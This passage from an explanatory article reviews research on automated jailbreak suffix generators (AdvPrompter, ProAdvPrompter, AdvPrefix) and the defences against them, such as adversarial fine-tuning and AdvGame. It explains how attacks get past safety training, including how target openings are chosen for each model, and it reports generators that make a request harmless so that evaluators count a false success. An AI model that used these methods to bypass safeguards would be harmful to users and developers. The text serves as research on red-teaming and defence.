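Although training uses the target model constantly, the finished generator takes an instruction and generates a suffix token by token without using the target model or evaluating L. It is therefore fully amortized, even though this takes many steps.

In use, however, testers often combine the generator with a very short search. They can sample several suffixes, try each on the target model and keep any that succeed. This search uses only the target model's replies. It resembles the tutorial's safeguard of checking each prediction. Checking is easier here than in many continuous problems, because any suffix that exposes a failure will do, even if it isn't the best.

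Paulus and colleagues also combined the generator more closely with search, in a method they call amortized AutoDAN. The trained generator proposes candidates, and AutoDAN's search evaluates them against the target model, one instruction at a time. This version is semi-amortized because it uses the objective while predicting. But its training doesn't account for the search that follows, so it is more like a warm start than like the models that learn through their own solver. Amos classifies POPLIN, a similar two-stage method for robot control, as semi-amortized too.

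### Outside the tutorial's scope

AdvPrompter departs from the tutorial most clearly in its domain. Text is discrete, so AdvPrompter faces the same difficulty with derivatives that led Amos to leave discrete problems out of the tutorial. The tutorial's vocabulary still applies to text, but the standard method for objective-based training does not, because it multiplies the gradient of the objective by the gradient of the model.

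Text could formally be brought back into scope by choosing a probability distribution over suffixes instead of a single suffix, much as the autoencoder chooses a Gaussian. But a Gaussian in the autoencoder can be described with a short list of numbers, while an arbitrary distribution over 20-token suffixes needs about 10¹⁰⁰ numbers, one for each possible suffix. A language model avoids writing out this list by computing the probabilities token by token. The problem is then continuous, but it is still hard because the objective is the average over samples that PPO was meant to lower.

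The solution map may not be smooth either, since two instructions that differ by one word may need quite different suffixes. A generator can still do well if many suffixes work for each instruction, because it can learn to produce ones that vary predictably with the instruction.

AdvPrompter also amortizes over instructions but not over target models. The target model's parameters φ are part of the objective, so when a developer retrains the model, every instruction becomes a new optimization problem. The tutorial allows for objectives that change during training. An autoencoder's objective, for example, depends on the network that rebuilds the images, which is also being trained. But both of the autoencoder's networks learn to improve the same quantity, while a developer who trains a model to resist the generator's suffixes is working against the generator, which then has to learn a different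 solution map.

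## Results, criticisms and successors, 2024–2026

Paulus and colleagues trained the generator on 312 AdvBench instructions and set aside 104 for tuning and another 104 for the final test. The targets were open models from 2023, such as Vicuna-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b-chat, which newer models have since replaced. The success rates are therefore out of date, but the experiment is still a good test of whether a model can learn to predict the results of a search over text.

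### When training pays for itself

The finished generator writes a suffix in one to two seconds. GCG and AutoDAN needed about 21 to 23 minutes to search for one from scratch. But training the generator against a target with 7 billion parameters took 16 hours and 12 minutes on average, or 972 minutes. By the break-even formula from the first section, C/(s − p), with p small enough to ignore:

972 / 22.9 ≈ 42 and 972 / 20.6 ≈ 47

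Amortization starts to save time at roughly 42 to 47 instructions, assuming comparable hardware. For 500 instructions, separate searches would take 172 to 191 hours, while the generator would take under 17 hours, including training.

*LIAR* (2024), which presents a rival attack, reports timings less favourable to AdvPrompter. AdvPrompter took 22 hours including setup, while GCG took 16 minutes for one search and 25 hours for a hundred. These timings put the break-even point nearer 80 or 90 instructions. With either set of timings, AdvPrompter has to reach break-even again for each new target model.

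GCG and AutoDAN took about six hours to find a universal suffix, which can then be reused without further optimization. The generator takes longer to train, so training it is worthwhile only if its suffixes work better.

### Weaker predictions, more attempts

These are the attack success rates on Vicuna-7b, in percent:

| Method | Training instructions, one attempt | Unseen instructions, one attempt | Unseen instructions, ten attempts |
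|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 56.7 | 33.4 | 87.5 |
| GCG, separate searches | 99.1 | – | – |
| AutoDAN, separate searches | 92.7 | – | – |
| GCG, universal suffix | 55.2 | 36.7 | 82.7 |
| AutoDAN, universal suffix | 53.2 | 63.2 | 84.9 |

With a single attempt, AdvPrompter's generator succeeded on 56.7 percent of the instructions it trained on, compared with 92.7 percent for AutoDAN's search. This difference is an amortization gap. AutoDAN is a fairer comparison than GCG, which solved an easier problem because its suffixes didn't have to resemble natural text. GCG's suffixes had a perplexity of about 92,000, while AutoDAN's averaged 83 and AdvPrompter's 12. On unseen instructions, the generator's success rate fell to 33.4 percent, the kind of generalization problem the tutorial warned about. AutoDAN's universal suffix did almost twice as well on those instructions with one attempt.

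Ten attempts change the picture. If every instruction were equally easy and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 33.4 percent per attempt would become

1 − (1 − 0.334)¹⁰ ≈ 98 percent

The measured rate was 87.5 percent, presumably because some instructions are harder than others and the generator's samples resemble each other. This is still slightly higher than the rate for either universal suffix. Generating ten suffixes takes at most 20 seconds, while ten fresh searches would take over three hours. Because a tester needs only one success, most of the generator's suffixes can fail, as long as it gives some working suffix a reasonable probability.

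Some of this improvement comes from the variety of attempts rather than from training, since the base model, with no adversarial training, also succeeded more often as the number of attempts grew.

The generator mostly failed against Llama2-7b-chat, which Meta had red-teamed heavily. It succeeded on 1.0 percent of unseen instructions with one attempt and 7.7 percent with ten. These rates rose to 12.5 and 46.1 percent after a warm start, in which the generator first learned from suffixes found against another model, Vicuna-13b. What it learned from one target evidently helped with another. On the training instructions, one attempt succeeded 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 23.7 percent for a separate GCG search, so there was almost no amortization gap.

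Paulus and colleagues trained the generator against Vicuna-13b and then, without further training, also tried its suffixes on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even a single attempt succeeded more often than the baselines did.

Amortized AutoDAN, which combines the generator with search, matched or beat AutoDAN's success rate in a test on 20 instructions and ran about ten times faster. However, the tester needs access to the target model's probabilities for every new instruction. In the optimal transport experiments, refinement by a solver similarly made up for an imperfect prediction.

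The claims have become more modest over time. In the 2024 preprint, Paulus and colleagues described their results as state-of-the-art, but in the conference version they called them "highly competitive". In 2025 slides on AdvPrompter, they wrote that amortization "fixes" all three difficulties of solving for one prompt at a time. By 2026, Amos had changed this to "helps with", which fits the evidence better.

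### What counts as a success

All these figures depend on how the evaluator recognizes a successful attack. The default method was keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success unless it contains a phrase typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". This method misses a success when a model apologizes and then complies, and it counts a failed attack as a success when a model answers a different, harmless question.

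Paulus and colleagues therefore rescored some of the results with StrongREJECT, which has GPT-4 grade each reply between 0 and 1. On Vicuna-7b, AdvPrompter's score fell from 87.5 to 72.8 percent at ten attempts and from 33.4 to 22.7 percent at one. They write that the ranking of the methods stayed the same, which is true at ten attempts but not at one attempt on Mistral-7b. There, AdvPrompter led GCG's universal suffix 54.3 to 46.2 under keyword matching but trailed it 35.1 to 41.4 under StrongREJECT.

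Results from outside tests vary even more. *GASP* (2024), which introduces another suffix generator, tested AdvPrompter using its own evaluator. Against Llama-2-7b, AdvPrompter succeeded on 51 percent of AdvBench prompts at ten attempts, far above the original 7.7 percent. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the rate was 39 percent. Against Mistral-7b, the rate was 95 percent on AdvBench and 76 percent on HarmBench. The lower rates on HarmBench may reflect poor generalization beyond AdvBench, or HarmBench may be harder.

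Di, He and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed criticism in *ProAdvPrompter*, which builds directly on the method. They object to the original method's low success rate on well-aligned models, and argue that the generator often learns to make the request harmless. In one example, the suffix turned a request about explosives into one for a cake recipe. The target model answered, and keyword matching would count that as a successful attack.

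Di and colleagues also showed that the weaker targets make poor tests. Wrapping the instruction in a fixed template, without a generator, succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time against Vicuna-7b, Vicuna-13b and Mistral-7b. It succeeded about 1 percent of the time against Llama2-7b-chat and Llama3-8b, so they concentrated on those two.

ProAdvPrompter combines the template with two stages of training. The first uses the same kind of search and imitation as AdvPrompter. In the second, the generator writes suffixes without search, a judge checks the target model's replies, and the generator trains only on suffixes that worked. This stage selects suffixes by the target model's actual replies rather than by the probability of a fixed reply. A filter leaves out instructions that already have many successes, so that the hard ones count for more.

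With ten attempts per unseen instruction, ProAdvPrompter succeeded on 103 of 104 instructions (99.04 percent) against both Llama2-7b-chat and Llama3-8b. AdvPrompter succeeded on 7.7 percent against Llama2-7b-chat, or 46.1 percent with its warm start, and on 47.1 percent against Llama3-8b. The figures in ProAdvPrompter's abstract, 99.68 and 97.12 percent, are for the training instructions. All of these figures come from keyword matching, so the criticism about false positives applies to them too. But Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognize harmful content, classified 93.59 percent of the training instructions as successes against Llama2-7b-chat. AdvPrompter's poor results on that model therefore do not reflect a limit of amortization itself.

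### Training the target to resist

A generator that needs little compute to produce attacks can also be used to produce training data. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 adversarial prompts for each of two target models, paired them with refusals, and fine-tuned the models on the pairs. For Mistral-7b, the attack success rate with six attempts fell from 93.3 to 1.9 percent on the validation instructions, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 59.4 to 59.1. Vicuna-7b's attack success rate fell from 81.8 to 3.8 percent, with an equally small change in MMLU.

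However, the near-zero rates are for the old generator. When Paulus and colleagues trained it further against the fine-tuned models, it regained some of its success but was still roughly three times less effective than against the original models. The fine-tuned models had become more robust, but much of the apparent gain was resistance to that one generator. Any fixed set of attacks has the same problem. For example, a Stanford measurement database has results for 50 prompts from Paulus and colleagues' AdvPrompter, and a model can learn to refuse those 50 without becoming safer in general.

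MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests, because multiple-choice questions about history or physics give the model little reason to refuse. A model that refused everything resembling a dangerous question could score well on both measures and still frustrate users.

In his 2026 slides, Amos writes that there "could be much better defenses" and that this one was just easy to explore. The abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *On meta prompt optimization and coding agents*, describes a broader programme of quantifying the objective, optimizing the prompt, and building the improvement back into the model. His next two projects on prompting dealt with the first and last of these steps.

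### A better target reply

AdvPrompter's objective rewards a suffix for making a fixed reply likely, and Amos acknowledges in his slides that such a target "can only go so far". He suggests either having a language model judge the replies, which gives up derivatives, or keeping a target reply but choosing it more carefully.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, took the second route. They first ran GCG with the usual target opening on four models and labelled the 800 replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, realistic and on topic, and about 90 percent of the attacks failed. Existing judges often overcounted successes, and for Gemma-2 they could inflate a true success rate of 10 percent to nearly 40 percent.

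The cause might have been a weak optimizer or a bad objective. To find out which, Zhu and colleagues wrote the target opening into the model's reply and let the model continue from there, which minimizes the objective without any search. Outright refusals disappeared, but most replies still failed because the model stopped after the opening or continued with something harmless, and a better optimizer could not have prevented these failures.

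The usual opening was also unnecessarily hard to reach, since it ignores how each model normally begins its answers. AdvPrefix selects openings for each target by two criteria: the model tends to continue them with a full answer, and it already finds them fairly likely. It can also accept any of several openings. If R is the set of acceptable openings r, the new objective is

−log Σ p_φ(r | x, q), summed over r in R

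In the poetry example, R might contain "Here is a poem" and "Here is a short poem". If a suffix makes the model always use the first, the probabilities sum to 1 and the objective is 0, its best possible value. Adding up a separate loss for each opening would instead give −log 1 − log 0, which is infinite. Summing the probabilities therefore allows the search to succeed with a suffix that reliably produces any one opening, without having to make all of them likely.

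With openings chosen this way, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16 to 70 percent, and to 80 percent when the search could rewrite the whole prompt. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety training had not generalized to openings the model hadn't seen. They add that none of the replies contained materially harmful information beyond what is already on the internet.

AdvPrefix tested its new objective with GCG and AutoDAN, which search separately for each prompt, and not with a trained generator. In principle it is easy to combine with amortization, because it changes f and leaves the amortization model alone. In their 2025 slides, Paulus and colleagues remark that most optimization methods can be amortized. They also ask which policies a model should enforce, a question that comes before the choice of objective.

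### Training attacker and defender together

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies the other remedy, a language model as judge, to defence. Its method, AdvGame, trains two language models at the same time, an attacker that rewrites requests and a defender that answers them.

It argues that sequential training, which alternates between a finished attacker and a finished defender, is inefficient and can be unstable. Each model is trained against an opponent that is about to change, as AdvPrompter's retrained generator had shown. AdvGame updates both models at every step, so each keeps adapting to the other's current behaviour.

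The closest earlier method is Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues, 2025). It also trains the attacker and defender together, but it uses one model for both roles and treats the contest as zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Paulus and colleagues reject both choices. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore unsafe as a defender. Sharing parameters can also teach the attacker to refuse to attack.

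The trouble with a zero-sum game is that it makes the attacker's task too easy. Suppose the request is harmful and the defender scores 1 for steering the user towards safe, related information, and 0 for anything else:

| Defender's reply | Defender's score | Attacker's score, zero-sum | Attacker's score, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
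| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum game, the attacker is rewarded as much when the defender produces gibberish as when it gives a harmful answer, so the attacker may learn only to confuse the defender. AdvGame's attacker gains nothing from gibberish. When a request is harmless, the defender should help, and the attacker is rewarded for making it hold back. The attacker is therefore always rewarded for getting the defender to mistake one kind of request for the other. This also discourages the defender from refusing everything.

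The actual judge compares two replies and picks the better one rather than assigning scores like these, because language models are more reliable at comparing replies than at giving absolute grades.

The main results, in percent, compare each original model with the versions trained by Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. WildJailbreak and Do Anything Now are collections of jailbreak prompts, and Arena-Hard measures how well a model answers difficult user requests.

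| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B: original / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame | Llama3.1-8B: original / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench (lower is better) | 31.6 / 16.8 / 4.7 | 25.0 / 14.9 / 7.4 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak (lower is better) | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5 | 58.6 / 11.5 / 6.4 |
| Attack success, Do Anything Now (lower is better) | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3 | 49.3 / 32.3 / 42.0 |
| MMLU | 71.8 / 71.9 / 71.8 | 69.3 / 64.8 / 69.1 |
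| Arena-Hard | 55.5 / 52.2 / 61.3 | 33.6 / 13.6 / 41.0 |
| Compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 100.0 / 98.4 / 94.4 | 98.8 / 72.8 / 69.9 |

On Qwen, AdvGame is clearly the better method, though compliance fell slightly. The Llama results are more mixed. AdvGame preserved usefulness far better than Self-RedTeam did, but Self-RedTeam resisted the Do Anything Now prompts better, and AdvGame's compliance with harmless prompts that look suspicious fell by almost 29 points. Paulus and colleagues describe the decrease in compliance as slight, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama figure.

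These attacks were fixed in advance, while PAIR and TAP adapt readable prompts to the model under attack. PAIR succeeded 7.2 percent of the time against the AdvGame-trained Qwen and TAP 10.0 percent, compared with 37.2 and 40.3 percent for Self-RedTeam. GCG succeeded 25.3 percent of the time against AdvGame, slightly more than the 23.4 percent for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame trains only on readable attacks and leaves unreadable ones to perplexity filters.

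It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the game itself. In one variant on Qwen, the attacker learned the required format but never learned to attack better. Attack success hardly changed on HarmBench, rising from 4.7 to 5.1 percent, but roughly doubled on WildJailbreak, from 8.5 to 16.6 percent. Replacing the comparisons with absolute grades raised the rates more, to 14.1 and 30.8 percent, which suggests that a reliable judge helped more than a learning attacker in these experiments.

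AdvGame keeps the central idea of amortization, since its attacker generates an attack directly from a request, without searching. Given ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 55.6 percent of HarmBench's test requests against the original Qwen, compared with 61.6 percent for GCG, 48.8 percent for TAP and 45.0 percent for PAIR. Against the original Llama, it succeeded on 34.4 percent, the lowest rate of the four.

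The newer method replaces AdvPrompter's cycle of search and imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the attacker learns from which of its two attempts the judge ranks higher. When AdvPrompter's developers tried reinforcement learning, they suspected that rewards were too rare to learn from. Comparisons may ease that problem, because a judge can often rank two failed attacks. The attacker also trains alongside the target, so it no longer has to start over whenever the target changes. The newer method uses far more computation, with up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors per run, or 768 processor-hours, compared with about 32 on older A100s for AdvPrompter, but the larger figure includes training the defender.
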